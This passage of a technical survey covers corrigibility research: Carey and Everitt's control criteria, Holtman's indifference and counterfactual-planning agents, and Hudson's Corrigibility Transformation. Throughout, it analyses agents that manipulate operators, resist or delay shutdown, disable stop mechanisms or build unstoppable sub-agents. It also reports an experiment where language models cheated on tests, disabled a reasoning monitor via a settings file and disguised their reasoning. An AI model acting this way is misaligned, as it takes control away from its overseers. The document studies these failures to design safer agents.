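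*Human Control* uses a chatbot as its running example. The user is equally likely to value the conversation at 1 or at −1, and ending it is worth 0. An honest chatbot that obeys the user gives an expected utility of 1/2. A chatbot that manipulates the user into making the opposite request and then disobeys it gives the same expected utility. The manipulative chatbot always stops when it should, but it leaves the user without control. If the user came to care about being obeyed, this chatbot would do worse than one that was switched off.

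Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if, after any change in the human's values and behavior that keeps them vigilant, the human would still do at least as well as under a shutdown.

An indifferent agent can easily fall short of these criteria. Carey and Everitt show that, under four assumptions, the 2015 form of indifference produces a weaker kind of instructability, in which the agent obeys only in situations that arise. The human must be vigilant whenever the agent is indifferent, the agent must still be able to obey after its first action, every instruction must have some chance of occurring, and a shutdown must never do harm on average. Vigilance and caution therefore come from the first and last assumptions, not from the correction term.

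They also describe a case in which an indifferent agent manipulates its operator. The operator wants a shutdown half the time and, if left alone, requests one exactly when they want it. The agent earns a small bonus for manipulating the operator, who then sometimes fails to make a request. An indifferent agent obeys every request it receives, but it manipulates the operator to earn the bonus. The operator does worse on average than if the agent had always shut down.

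A causally indifferent agent, based on Jessica Taylor's work, does the same. It maximizes

$$E[R_N\mid\text{do}(H=1)]+E[R_S\mid\text{do}(H=0)]$$

The agent prepares for both possible instructions while ignoring its influence over which one the operator gives. It therefore has a reason to avoid building sub-agents that won't stop, but it still gets the bonus if it manipulates the operator.

Carey and Everitt include Holtman's work among the indifference methods, but their proof covers the 2015 version, which has no g_c. They object that an indifferent agent may build disobedient sub-agents. This objection applies fully to f_c alone but only partly to f_c with g_c, because the g_c penalty rules out large unstoppable car lines. Adding g_c still doesn't provide full obedience, because S = 0 requires every sub-agent to stop, including the smaller car line and the engine line. Carey and Everitt's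 definition covers these cases because it counts all sub-agents, but they acknowledge that shutdown is difficult to define when a system has passed its work to other agents.

The penalty does not protect people's vigilance. Before the button is pressed, Holtman's agent acts like a maximizer of R′_N, so it would take the bonus for manipulating the operator. The penalty wouldn't apply, because shutdown would work perfectly if the operator requested it. In the car factory, the agent might suppress a report on exhaust fumes to sell more cars. People would then take longer to discover the problem with petrol cars, even though the agent had no incentive to delay the button press.

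The penalty is closest to caution, since both concern the consequences of a shutdown. But g_c evaluates those consequences with R_S, while Carey and Everitt use the human's utility. Suppose a hospital comes to depend on electricity from the petrol car line. Stopping the line would endanger patients, but R_S counts only cars, so the agent has no reason to prevent this dependence. Designers could add the hospital to R_S if they thought of it before starting the agent.

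Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximizes a reward subject to all three criteria. The agent would need the human's true utility function to check vigilance and caution directly. They concede that if designers had this function, they could simply build an agent to maximize it, and instructions would be much less useful.

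## Repeated goal updates and planning in a counterfactual world

A stop button lets people correct an agent only once, and designers have to finish defining the shutdown goal R_S before they start the agent. People also usually want to keep using an agent after they correct it. If the owners of a car factory find a loophole in the goal of the agent that runs it, they want to fix the loophole and keep the factory running.

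Holtman therefore suggests using R_S to make the agent quickly accept an authorized new version of R_N. Once people know what has gone wrong, they can write the stopping behavior they need into the new version. R_S did not cover the line that builds only petrol engines, because it counts finished cars. An update could name that line and set out the steps for closing it. These instructions may still be hard to write, but Holtman expects writing them to be easier than specifying a safe shutdown in advance.

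### A goal that people can replace

In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman gives authorized people an input terminal through which they can upload a new reward function as often as they like. He splits the agent's reward function into two parts. The payload reward function is the current goal, such as making petrol cars, and each upload replaces it. The container reward function stays the same for the agent's whole life, and looks up and applies the current payload at each step. The agent's incentive to protect its reward function now covers only the container, not a faulty payload.

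Without further safeguards, the agent could greatly raise its utility by getting people to use this terminal to upload a payload that gives a huge reward for every step. Penalizing this would again give the agent a reason to search for loopholes, so Holtman instead applies a correction term, which he calls a balancing term, at every update.

Let i be the payload that the terminal sends now, p the payload it sent one step earlier, and x the rest of the world. The container reward function is

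$$R_{sl}(ipx,\,i'p'x')=i(x,x')+V_p(ipx)-V_i(ipx)$$

V_p is the utility, measured by the old payload, that an agent could still get if it pursued that payload from now on and ignored the terminal. V_i is the same quantity for the new payload. While nobody uploads anything, i and p are the same function, so the two values cancel. After an upload, the agent receives a bonus of V_p for the goal it has lost and a deduction of V_i for the goal it has gained. The single-press term did the same for R_N and R_S, but here people can write the new goal while the agent is running.

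The endless factory can illustrate two successive updates. Under the first payload, petrol cars earn a reward of 20 per step, worth 200 in total. After step 6, people upload a second payload that subtracts reward for petrol cars and gives 10 per step for electric ones, worth 100 in total. After step 11, they upload the first payload again.

| Steps | Source of reward | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
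| 1 to 6 | Petrol cars, 20 per step | 93.7 |
| 7 | First balancing term, 200 − 100 = 100 | 53.1 |
| 7 to 11 | Electric cars, 10 per step | 21.8 |
| 12 | Second balancing term, 100 − 200 = −100 | −31.4 |
| 12 onward | Petrol cars, 20 per step | 62.8 |
| Total | | 200.0 |

The total is the same as if nobody had ever used the terminal. At the second update, the agent expects 200 from petrol cars and a balancing term of −100, which leaves 100, the same as it would have earned by continuing with electric cars. The second update therefore doesn't change the value of the electric car payload at the first update, and the same reasoning works backwards through any number of updates. The agent also gains nothing from a payload that gives a million per step, because a deduction of 10 million would cancel the payload's total value of 10 million.

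Holtman designed the layer to leave people in control, even when they make a bad decision. He illustrates this with a similar reversal, in which people go back to petrol cars. This increases the risk of runaway global warming, but the agent does nothing to stop them.

He proves two properties of this agent. The first is that in every state it takes the same action as an agent that will maximize the current payload forever:

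$$\pi^*_{sl}(ipx)=\pi^*_{i}(ipx)$$

This requires the terminal to report the previous payload correctly, since the agent needs it to calculate the balancing term. The second property is that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. Holtman proves that the agent acts the same way in two worlds that differ only in what determines those signals. This proof also needs a shielding condition, under which the signal inside the computer affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. The condition is similar to C3, the condition behind virtual self-sabotage.

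Unlimited updates make the earlier penalty g_c too narrow. It preserved the factory's ability to make electric cars, but people might later want a product that nobody had in mind at the start. An agent that plans as if its payload were permanent tends to over-specialize. Holtman therefore suggests choosing a varied set F of possible payloads and adding a penalty function C_k for each:

$$R_{PF}=R_P+\sum_{k\in F}C_k\bigl(V_k(x)\bigr)$$

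R_P is the petrol car payload, and V_k(x) is what an agent could earn if it started pursuing payload k in state x. If F includes a payload for paperclips, the agent has a reason to keep machines that could make them. These penalties are part of the payload, so people can adjust them through the terminal.

### Lobbying for other reasons

The power cut example showed that the agent may still resist a change of goal if it expects people to punish disobedience afterwards. Holtman built a simulation with this weakness. If people upload the electric car payload and the factory keeps making petrol cars, they conclude that something is broken. After three such steps, they attack the factory and permanently disable its petrol car equipment. The agent can delay this attack by lobbying, just as it can delay the upload.

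The agent switches to electric cars as soon as the new payload arrives, so no attack happens. But V_p describes a factory that ignores the upload, so the agent has to imagine an attack when it calculates the bonus. If the factory ran forever and the agent couldn't delay the attack, it would imagine making petrol cars for three steps and then electric cars, which earn 10 per step under the old payload. The bonus would fall from 200 to 127.1. An upload would then lower the agent's utility by 72.9, which gives it a reason to lobby for a later upload.

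Holtman ran the 25-step factory at several levels of lobbying power. The agent didn't lobby at 0.3 or below, lobbied at every level he tested from 0.4 to 0.8, and didn't lobby at 1.0 or above. The first property explains this pattern. Before the upload, the agent acts exactly like a petrol car maximizer whose terminal does nothing. That maximizer has a reason to delay the attack, but because of discounting it lobbies as late as it can. Holtman reports both the agent's real actions and the ones it imagines when calculating V_p:

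| Lobbying power | Real actions before the upload | Imagined actions after the upload |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Six steps of petrol cars | Four steps of lobbying and one of petrol cars, then the attack |
| 0.4 | Four steps of petrol cars and four of lobbying | Four steps of lobbying and one of petrol cars, then the attack |
| 1.0 | Six steps of petrol cars | Two steps of petrol cars, then lobbying almost until production ends |

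At 0.3, all the lobbying would come after the upload, and by then the real agent is making electric cars. At 0.4, lobbying for eight steps is worthwhile, so the agent has to begin before the upload. At 1.0, each lobbying action delays the attack by a full step, so all the lobbying can again wait until after the upload.

Holtman finds it encouraging that the incentive disappears when the agent becomes more powerful. But the result depends on how soon the attack follows the upload and how easily the agent can delay it, so it may not hold in other worlds.

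This is the "lobbying for other reasons" that Holtman says the six desiderata don't rule out. He is right if desideratum 2 concerns only the terminal's signal, which the agent is indifferent to. On a more literal reading, the agent fails desideratum 2 because it has an incentive to keep people from using the terminal.

In *New paper*, Holtman explains that people's use of the terminal may be correlated with another event that matters to the agent. When the agent tries to manage that event, it also influences when people use the terminal. He suspects that a better balancing term exists, but that it would rely on special features designers would first have to add to the agent's environment. Finding such a term remains an open problem, and Holtman says it is unclear whether any design could remove the incentive in all real-life cases.

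Designers could also penalize particular kinds of interference that a sensor can detect, such as a robot restraining someone who is walking to the terminal. Holtman thinks this may sometimes add protection, but nobody can build a sensor that detects unwanted manipulation in general.

### Planning with a goal that never changes

The balancing term makes the agent plan as if its payload will never change, so designers could try building that assumption into its plans directly. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) does this with two models. The learning world represents the agent's actual surroundings, where it acts and gathers observations. The planning world is a projection of the future that the agent builds from those observations each time it chooses an action. Designers deliberately make this projection wrong in one respect, by having the payload never change. The agent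 finds the best action in the planning world and then performs it in the real world.

In Holtman's example, an agent can use a step either to make 10 paperclips, worth 10 under its current payload, or to upload a new payload worth $10^{10000}$ per step. If its planning world is accurate, it uploads the new payload, and it would fight people for control of the terminal even with only a 1% chance of winning. In the altered planning world, the agent can still upload the new payload, but it continues to score the future by its current one. Uploading would lose it 10 paperclips and gain it nothing, so it makes the paperclips.

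A causal influence diagram shows what has changed. Such a diagram has a node for each decision, event and reward, and an arrow from one node to another wherever the first directly affects the second. This example needs only five nodes:

- A is the action that the agent takes now.
- X is the state of the world after that action.
- I₀ is the payload that the terminal sends now.
- I₁ is the payload that it sends in the next step.
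- R₁ is the reward in the next step.

In the accurate planning world, the action can affect the reward along two paths. On the path A → X → R₁, it changes how many paperclips the agent can make. On the path A → I₁ → R₁, it changes how much reward the agent gets for them.

Holtman cuts the second path by replacing the arrow from I₁ to R₁ with one from I₀ to R₁. The terminal has already sent I₀, so the agent can't change it. He reroutes the arrows for later rewards in the same way. He also removes the arrows from later signals to later actions, so a new payload doesn't affect what the agent does in the planning world.

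The car factory example shows why this leads to the same behavior as a balancing term. Suppose people will upload the electric car payload after step 6.

1. After the upload, an agent with the balancing term expects 100 from electric cars and a balancing term of 100, which makes 200.
2. An agent with the altered planning world imagines making petrol cars forever under the old payload, which is also worth 200 from that point.
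3. Both agents expect the same income before the upload, and what follows it always has the same value too, because V_i + (V_p − V_i) equals V_p. They therefore rank their actions in the same order.
4. When the upload arrives, the second agent constructs a new planning world in which the electric car payload is the permanent one. It switches to electric cars, as the first agent does.

Holtman says that the 2021 design produces exactly the same behavior as the 2020 agent, so its advantage is clarity. The 2020 agent has to simulate two alternative futures at each update, and he needed dense proofs to show that the balancing term had the right effect. He had also tried to draw a causal diagram of that agent, but the same diagram fitted an agent with no balancing term, because it showed only which nodes affect which and not how each agent calculates its rewards. In the 2021 design, a reader can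 see the safety property by checking where the diagram's arrows go.

Holtman uses the same method for a stop button, which has no effect on the agent in the planning world. He considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realize that the button interferes with its reward and develop an incentive to remove it. He answers that only the agent in the planning world maximizes that reward. The real agent performs the actions that the planning process selects and has no further goal that removing the button would serve. This answer is convincing for an agent with exactly this structure, but it depends on the planning process staying as the designers specified it.

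### Which paths to reward remain

Several researchers have studied how to read an agent's incentives from such diagrams. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, examined which nodes an agent could have an incentive to observe or control. Under an early definition, an agent had an incentive to control a variable if it would gain from being able to set that variable to any value. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that this definition includes events the agent can't feasibly bring about. For example, it implies that a farmer has an incentive to control the weather.

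*Agent Incentives* (2021) uses a narrower idea, the instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive on a variable X if its utility would change depending on how it chose to affect X, supposing it could make that choice separately from how its decision affects everything else. For diagrams with one decision, the paper proves that the incentive is possible exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a reward. Without such a path, no agent that fits the diagram can have the incentive, whatever the probabilities and rewards are. A path means that some agents that fit the diagram have the incentive, but not necessarily all of them.

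Holtman relies on the first half of this result, although his agents make a decision at every step. He calls an agent indifferent to a node if its expected utility in the planning world does not depend on what determines that node. His agents are indifferent to future terminal signals because no path leads from those signals to a reward.

*Human Control* cites the causal analysis as showing that indifference methods remove the instrumental control incentive on people's instructions. It also describes causal indifference as a kind of path-specific objective, in which the agent counts only the effects of its actions along certain causal paths. Holtman's planning world similarly excludes the path through the terminal's signal. But a causally indifferent agent prepares for both possible instructions, while Holtman's agent prepares only for a future without updates.

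The result protects only one node in Holtman's diagram, the digital signal that reaches the agent's computer. The physical terminal and the people who use it belong to X, which still has a path to the reward. In the lobbying simulation, the agent's action affected when people used the terminal, their use of it led to an imagined attack, and the attack reduced petrol car production. None of these effects passed through the signal. The 2021 agent has the same incentive, because people in its planning world also find that their terminal doesn't work.

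An agent that is indifferent to the signal might still take the terminal apart for spare parts or turn it into paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and keeping a supply of parts and scrap metal closer by, so that the agent always has an easier source of materials. He wants designers to make these arrangements easy for the agent to recognize, because they help only if its planning world includes them.

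Coercion is harder to prevent. A paperclip maximizer might threaten to kill people unless they help it, and its threats would be more effective if it first blocked access to the stop button. If people could always reach the button in time, the plan would fail in the planning world too, and the agent would have no reason to try it. Holtman also adds an automatic stop that triggers when the agent's expected utility in the planning world exceeds a set limit. This might shut the agent down before it begins a plan with very high expected utility. But a plan with lower expected utility could stay below the limit, and Holtman concedes that the agent would then be unsafe.

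Designers can't solve these problems by cutting every path through X, because the agent also needs those paths to earn reward for making paperclips. Holtman points out that deleting all the reward nodes would make an agent indifferent to everything, but its goal would then no longer affect what it does.

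## Hudson's transformation: rewarding each action as if updates were refused

Holtman's agents always obey people's terminal, but they plan as if it had no effect. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson gives the agent the power to refuse updates but removes its reason to use it. An update can be any change of goal, including a switch to the goal of shutting down immediately. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, a forum post that introduced the design, compares giving the agent this power to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button.

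### How the transformation works

Suppose a robot earns 32 for reaching a goal square and has a discount factor of 0.95. The direct route takes five steps but crosses a tile that shuts the robot down with 90% probability. Another route takes nine steps and passes a button that disables the tile. The reward, discount factor and shutdown probability come from an experiment by Hudson, but the route lengths are only illustrative, and each route is treated here as a single choice.

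Reaching the square on the fifth step is worth 32 × 0.95⁴ = 26.1, and reaching it on the ninth is worth 32 × 0.95⁸ = 21.2. But the robot has only a 10% chance of completing the direct route, so that route's expected value is only 2.6, and the robot takes the detour and disables the tile.

Hudson's method changes the robot's goal in four steps:

1. Set the discount factor to zero, so that the robot cares only about the reward for its present choice and has no reason to keep its goal for later. The square is several steps away, so the robot would now ignore it unless each action also earned a reward for what it leads to. The new reward is therefore the action value Q_G, which is the discounted baseline reward that the robot can expect if it takes the action and then continues as well as it can. This step alone doesn't change the robot's behavior, because the detour still scores 21.2 and the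 direct route 2.6.
2. Let the robot refuse updates for free. Every action a now has two versions. The robot refuses any update that arrives during a₀ and accepts any that arrives during a₁. The direct route with a refusal is worth 26.1, so the robot no longer spends four extra steps on disabling the tile. It ignores the shutdown signal instead.
3. Give the accepting version the same reward as the refusing version. The direct route now scores 26.1 either way, so the robot is indifferent between accepting and refusing.
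4. Add a bonus δ for choosing the accepting version, which breaks the tie.

The transformed goal G_C has a discount factor of zero and the reward

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G^{\pi^{**}}(s,a_0)+\begin{cases}\delta&\text{if }i=1\\0&\text{if }i=0\end{cases}$$

The symbol π** means that the agent predicts its future as if it will keep acting like a baseline maximizer, which includes refusing updates. Without this assumption, the robot would account for its own later obedience. A shutdown tile three steps ahead would then make walking toward it less valuable, and the robot would again have a reason to disable the tile.

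With a bonus of 8, the four options score as follows:

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse updates | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Direct route, accept updates | 2.6 | 34.1 |
| Disable the tile, refuse updates | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Disable the tile, accept updates | 21.2 | 29.2 |

The robot now takes the direct route and accepts updates, so the tile shuts it down nine times out of ten.

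The bonus doesn't give the robot a reason to seek out the tile, because the robot earns the 8 for choosing to accept, whether or not a signal arrives. A route with no tiles and a route with ten tiles earn the same bonus. If the robot got the 8 only when it shut down, the bonus would add 7.2 to the direct route, which crosses the tile, and nothing to the detour. A large enough reward for shutting down would lead the robot to seek out tiles.

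The zero discount factor also keeps the bonuses from adding up. A robot that counted future bonuses at a discount factor of 0.95 could expect 8 in bonuses for every step it stayed active, worth up to 160 in total. It would have a reason to avoid shutdown, and to avoid the goal square if its work ended there.

The transformed agent also avoids the 2015 agent's bets with the button. In the coin example, that agent built an arm to press the button after tails because it left the losing worlds out of its calculation. The transformed agent calculates what it would earn if it refused the press. Refusing doesn't turn tails into heads, so the toss is worth 5 with or without the arm.

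Sometimes a baseline maximizer would rather accept an update, for example because it comes with better equipment. Hudson suggests then using the higher of the two action values instead of the value of refusing. The agent then chooses the same actions as the baseline, but it may also have a reason to cause the update. The main proof covers only the simpler formula, which uses the value of refusing.

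### What counts as corrigible

Hudson's definition compares the real world, with transition probabilities P, to an altered world P_C. The two are the same except that, in some set of states C, a signal sent through a designated channel leaves the agent's goal unchanged. Let A*_P(s) be the set of optimal actions in state s. A goal is corrigible if, for every state s and every set C,

$$A^*_{P}(s)=A^*_{P_C}(s)$$

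The robot's original goal fails this test. With that goal, the robot takes the detour if it can't refuse updates, but it would take the direct route if the shutdown signal had no effect.

The definition rules out sensible preparation for an update as well as resistance to it. Holtman's factory agent bought equipment for making petrol cars just before people told it to stop making them. An agent that skipped this purchase because it foresaw the update would not be corrigible under this definition, since it would have bought the equipment if the update had no effect.

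The definition applies only to designated channels. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* justifies this limit on the grounds that an agent indifferent to every kind of shutdown might behave recklessly and would be easy for an adversary to manipulate. The post suggests building a robust network of channels, such as several buttons, a code phrase, a time limit and a switch that triggers if anyone disrupts the other channels. The agent still has an incentive to resist shutdown by any undesignated means, such as its developers cutting the mains supply.

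Hudson also defines three related properties:

- An interruptible goal gives the agent no reason to avoid being overridden partway through an action. Corrigibility alone allows an update to wait until the action is over, which may be too late if the action is dangerous.
- A recursively corrigible goal is corrigible and gives the agent an incentive to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible.
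- A goal incentivizes goal tampering if some action is optimal only because it may give the agent a different goal that scores better. To test for this, Hudson caps the value of each outcome with a changed goal at the value of the same outcome with the original goal, and checks whether the set of optimal actions changes.

### The theorems and their conditions

In the main theorem, Hudson proves that G_C is corrigible for every basic goal G. A goal is basic if its rewards don't depend on what goal the agent has. This includes a goal that rewards the agent based on the number of cars, but excludes one that rewards it for keeping its current goal.

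The proof uses the fact that the reward for each action depends on what would happen if the agent refused updates. When the agent refuses them, designated signals never change its goal, so P and P_C give the same predictions. Each action therefore earns the same reward in both worlds, so the optimal actions are the same.

The second half of the theorem concerns performance and requires Condition 1, which says that an action has the same effects whatever goal the agent has, apart from some probability that its goal stays the same. This resembles Holtman's condition C3. Under Condition 1, an agent with G_C can take the same base actions as a baseline maximizer while accepting updates. Base actions are what the agent does apart from accepting or refusing, such as which way it walks. If T is the step in which the first designated signal arrives, then

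$$V_{G,T}(s_{G_C})=V_{G,T}(s_G)$$

Here V_{G,T} is the expected baseline reward up to that step, and the subscript on s shows which goal the agent starts with. Real people may treat a corrigible agent differently, which would violate Condition 1. Hudson expects this to favor G_C, because people would be more willing to cooperate with it. The theorem also holds for an agent that can observe only part of the world, as long as it can observe its own goal.

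Hudson then proves that no other corrigible goal performs better than G_C. Under Condition 1, if designated signals never changed the agent's goal, no goal would earn an agent more baseline reward than G_C would. A corrigible agent has to act as it would in that world anyway, so its performance there sets the limit. This result doesn't measure how well an agent does across an update, so the factory with useless petrol equipment still counts as optimal.

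The transformed goal is also interruptible. Hudson proves that under Condition 2, every interruptible goal is, like this one, non-consequentialist, meaning that the agent's reward can't depend on what its action actually brings about. Condition 2 says that for every action there is another whose chance of triggering an update is greater than the total difference between the two actions' other outcomes. An interruption changes the result of an action, so an agent rewarded for results would care about which actions people are likely to interrupt. G_C avoids this by rewarding a prediction, which stays the same even if an interruption later makes it false.

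For the same reason, designers can reward the agent after it chooses an action but before it carries the action out. This timing matters if training goes slightly wrong and the agent comes to value the output of its reward function instead of the behavior the function was meant to reward. Such an agent would ordinarily gain by rewriting the function. Hudson proves that, under Condition 1, agents that have learned G_C in this distorted way have no incentive to tamper with their goal, because the change would come too late to affect the reward for making it. The proof still assumes a discount factor of zero.

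Hudson notes that the proofs largely follow from the definitions. Most doubts about the design therefore concern whether those definitions exclude the behavior people worry about, and whether an agent could refuse an update without losing utility.

### Sub-agents and successor agents

The basic transformation doesn't stop an agent from building machines that ignore shutdown commands. A baseline maximizer may prefer such machines because people can't interrupt their work and because the machines may be cheaper to build. Hudson's extension deals with each reason separately.

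To remove the benefit, designers let the agent refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, directly or indirectly. The agent scores its actions as if it refused all these updates, but earns its bonus for accepting them all. According to *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, an update to one of these later agents would need the approval of all its predecessors that are still active. A machine that people can stop is now as useful to the agent as one they can't, because the agent values both as if nobody would stop them.

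The difference in cost remains. In the earlier construction example, the agent saved 0.01 of baseline utility by leaving out the code that let its machines stop. To outweigh such savings, Hudson subtracts a penalty δ_P from the baseline before applying the transformation:

$$R_P(s,a)=Q_G(s,a)-\begin{cases}\delta_P&\text{if }a\in\mathcal{A}_{NRC}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The set A_NRC contains the actions that create agents without recursively corrigible goals. The penalty on these actions must be larger than the difference between the highest and lowest action values, so that no gain can outweigh it. Hudson proves that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible and performs as well as the penalized baseline until a signal arrives. The agent may do slightly worse than under the original baseline, for example by losing the 0.01 for the stop code.

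The proof assumes that designers already know which actions belong in A_NRC. Hudson leaves a full definition of creating an agent to other work and suggests forbidding the training of a neural network on an incorrigible goal as a short-term approximation. An agent could get around that rule by paying a contractor to do the training. Soares and colleagues raised the same objection to lists of penalties, but it is weaker here because the agent no longer gains when the machines it creates resist shutdown. It would look for a gap in the list only to avoid having to make them corrigible.

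*Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* says that a comprehensive definition of an agent is unlikely to be found, but that training a system to recognize agents is more promising. The post argues that a category that is too broad is better than one that is too narrow, since the agent would then only lose some useful actions. It also acknowledges that giving one agent a veto over updates to another would be an engineering challenge.

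The post also argues that this may not be a corrigibility problem. People don't want a corrigible agent to build an incorrigible one, but they don't want it to start a nuclear war either, and a general method for stopping agents from taking irreversible actions might prevent both. This division is reasonable, but a design without such a method would still fail desideratum 4.

### The experiments

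Hudson tested the transformation in two small grid worlds, using neural networks trained by an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts rewards. The transformation can use the critic's predictions as its action values.

In the shutdown task, the agent has to cross two tiles to reach its goal. Each tile shuts the agent down with a probability of 90% and has a button that disables the tile. Only one tile belongs to a designated channel, and Hudson wanted the agent to accept a shutdown from that tile but disable the other.

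In the fruit task, the agent initially earns a reward of 1 for each fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit is supervised. Picking a supervised fruit triggers an update signal with 90% probability, and an agent that accepts the signal switches to picking only ripe fruit. The agent should pick fruit without regard to supervision and accept any update that follows.

Hudson compared five versions of the agent, training each 64 times on the shutdown task and 32 times on the fruit task. One version received a small reward for an accepted update, another received a large reward, and a third could not refuse updates. The table gives percentages, and its shutdown results come from the setting with both tiles active.

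| Version | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the designated tile | Updated, fruit on 60% of tiles | Updated, fruit on 20% of tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 97.7 | 95.0 |
| Large reward for updates | 9.4 | 75.0 | 10.9 | 96.4 | 74.4 |
| Small reward for updates | 6.3 | 78.1 | 10.9 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Unable to refuse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 30.0 | 64.5 |
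| Standard training | 6.3 | 78.1 | 10.9 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The transformed agent accepted almost every shutdown it could, given that the designated tile sends a signal only 90% of the time. When the tile was off, the agent reached the goal in every run.

Without the option to refuse updates, the agent often disabled the designated tile instead, and in the fruit task it mostly avoided supervised fruit. With fruit on 60% of tiles, it picked 0.33 supervised fruits on average, compared with 7.82 after standard training, and it also picked fewer ripe fruits. An agent given the large reward would often ignore a ripe fruit next to it and look for a supervised one in order to get updated. The transformed agent had no reason to do this, because its bonus didn't depend on an update.

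The shutdown task is a weaker comparison than it appears in the table. The agent with the large reward received 128 for an accepted shutdown, four times the reward for reaching the goal, so refusing was a poor choice. In theory, it should even have kept stepping back onto the tile until a signal came. It accepted only 9.4% of the time because it had not learned which behavior earned the most reward. All five versions began with practice runs in which they took only refusing actions, then trained for 1,024 episodes, so the results depend partly on how quickly each reward could change that habit.

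Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, using 64 problems from ImpossibleBench. The tests in this set of coding tasks contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The prompt told the models to cheat, but warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and that nobody would run their code if the monitor detected a plan to cheat. The monitor was another language model.

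Under one prompt, a model's goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, and it could disable the monitor by writing a settings file. Under the corrigibility prompt, its goal was to think and write as though it would disable the monitor, but "without actually disabling the monitor". Averaged over the three models, the rate of disabling it fell from 73.4% to 1.0%. The rate fell from 87.5% to 3.1% for Kimi-K2.5, from 32.8% to zero for GPT-OSS-120B, and from 100% to zero for GLM-5-Turbo. The models still cheated on about nine tasks in ten, as their original goal required.

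The corrigibility prompt told the models not to disable the monitor, so the fall tests whether they follow instructions as much as it tests the theory. Nobody trained them on the transformed reward, and the prompt didn't mention a bonus or a discount factor. Hudson could have separated the two explanations with another prompt that kept the original goal and only added an instruction not to disable the monitor.

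When the models could disable the monitor under their original goal, they tried to disguise their reasoning to hide their plans in 17.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% under the corrigibility prompt. The prompt didn't forbid disguise, but a model that reasons as though the monitor will be off has no need to hide anything. This fits the idea that an imagined refusal removes the reason for other kinds of evasion. But almost all of the drop came from Kimi-K2.5, and the prompt told the models how to think. Hudson expects that applying the transformation in training would teach the behavior more robustly, but has not tested this on language models.

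### When blocking an update still pays

Hudson claims that the transformation meets desiderata 1, 2, 3 and 5, and that the extension covers desideratum 4. The claim about desideratum 2 depends on how much utility the agent loses by blocking the signal. In a footnote, Hudson concedes that the goal doesn't strictly discourage blocking an update when the agent loses nothing by it. If the route past the button also took five steps, both routes would score 34.1 with updates accepted, and the robot might take either. If it took four, the robot would prefer it and disable the tile on the way. Hudson therefore says that disrupting designated channels should lower the agent's utility. Holtman gave the same answer when his factory agent gained by touching its button.

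Refusal also has to be free, and in practice this depends on how people react. Suppose that people who see the robot ignore a shutdown signal pull its plug half the time, and that the plug is not a designated channel. The direct route with updates refused is then worth

$$26.1\times(1-0.9\times0.5)=14.3$$

With the bonus, it scores 22.3, while disabling the tile scores 29.2, so the robot takes the detour, even though it would have accepted the shutdown and nobody would have pulled the plug. It does so whenever people are more than about 21% likely to react this way. Its goal still meets Hudson's definition of corrigible, because the robot would make the same choice if the signal couldn't change its goal.

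Holtman's agent had the same weakness when it lobbied to delay an imagined attack on its factory. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* addresses a related worry, that a refusal might fail, by suggesting that the agent could predict its reward on the condition that the refusal succeeds. According to the post, this should be safe because the refusal would be extremely likely to succeed. A condition that also ruled out people's reaction to the refusal would no longer be likely to hold, because people who find that an agent has ignored a stop command are unlikely to leave it alone.

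An agent can also block an update by accident, for example if a robot drills through the cable of a shutdown button while hanging a shelf. The transformation doesn't discourage this, because the agent evaluates its actions as if it would refuse any signal the cable carried. The agent has no reason to repair the cable either. Hudson acknowledges such side effects and suggests combining the transformation with methods that make agents more conservative.

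The transformation also doesn't prevent harm before an update, since the agent pursues its baseline until then. According to *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, people could stop a corrigible paperclip maximizer in the middle of a takeover by saying "please stop", if the takeover isn't instantaneous. They also have to notice it in time. The agent gains nothing by hiding the plan from people who would use a designated channel, but it does gain by hiding it from people who would stop it another way.

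The post also assumes that the agent follows causal decision theory, judging each action only by what that action causes. Otherwise, even an agent with a zero discount factor might refuse updates. It might reason that earlier versions of itself made the same choice it is making now, and that a history of refusals would have left it in a better position. A commenter, Adrià, objected that language models can follow other decision theories and that reinforcement learning may favor them. Hudson replied that training would probably select against this and that developers could also train for causal reasoning directly, but was concerned that such training wouldn't be robust.

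### Comparison with Holtman's design

*Corrigibility Transformation*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, claims that no earlier goals were both corrigible and competitive. Holtman's 2020 design is a counterexample, at least by Hudson's standard of performance. Holtman's indifferent agent performs as well as a baseline maximizer until an update arrives, and Hudson's performance theorem also applies only up to the first signal.

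Hudson objects to another earlier proposal, *Safely Interruptible Agents* by Orseau and Armstrong, because it leaves the agent and the shutdown signals out of the modelled world. Holtman's models include both, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

The two designs often lead to the same behavior. In the endless car factory, Hudson's agent would value petrol cars as if it refused the new payload, so it would ignore the coming change as Holtman's agent does. It would buy the same useless equipment and let its electric car line decay. Designers could add Holtman's penalty g_c to the baseline before transforming it, since the penalty depends on the state of the factory, not on the agent's goal.

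The transformation does improve on Holtman's balancing term in some ways. That term subtracts the value of the new goal, so the agent has to estimate how much utility it could get from a goal it may never have seen. Hudson's formula has no such deduction, so it also removes the incentive for virtual self-sabotage, in which Holtman's agent built a device that made the new goal look worthless in its own calculations.

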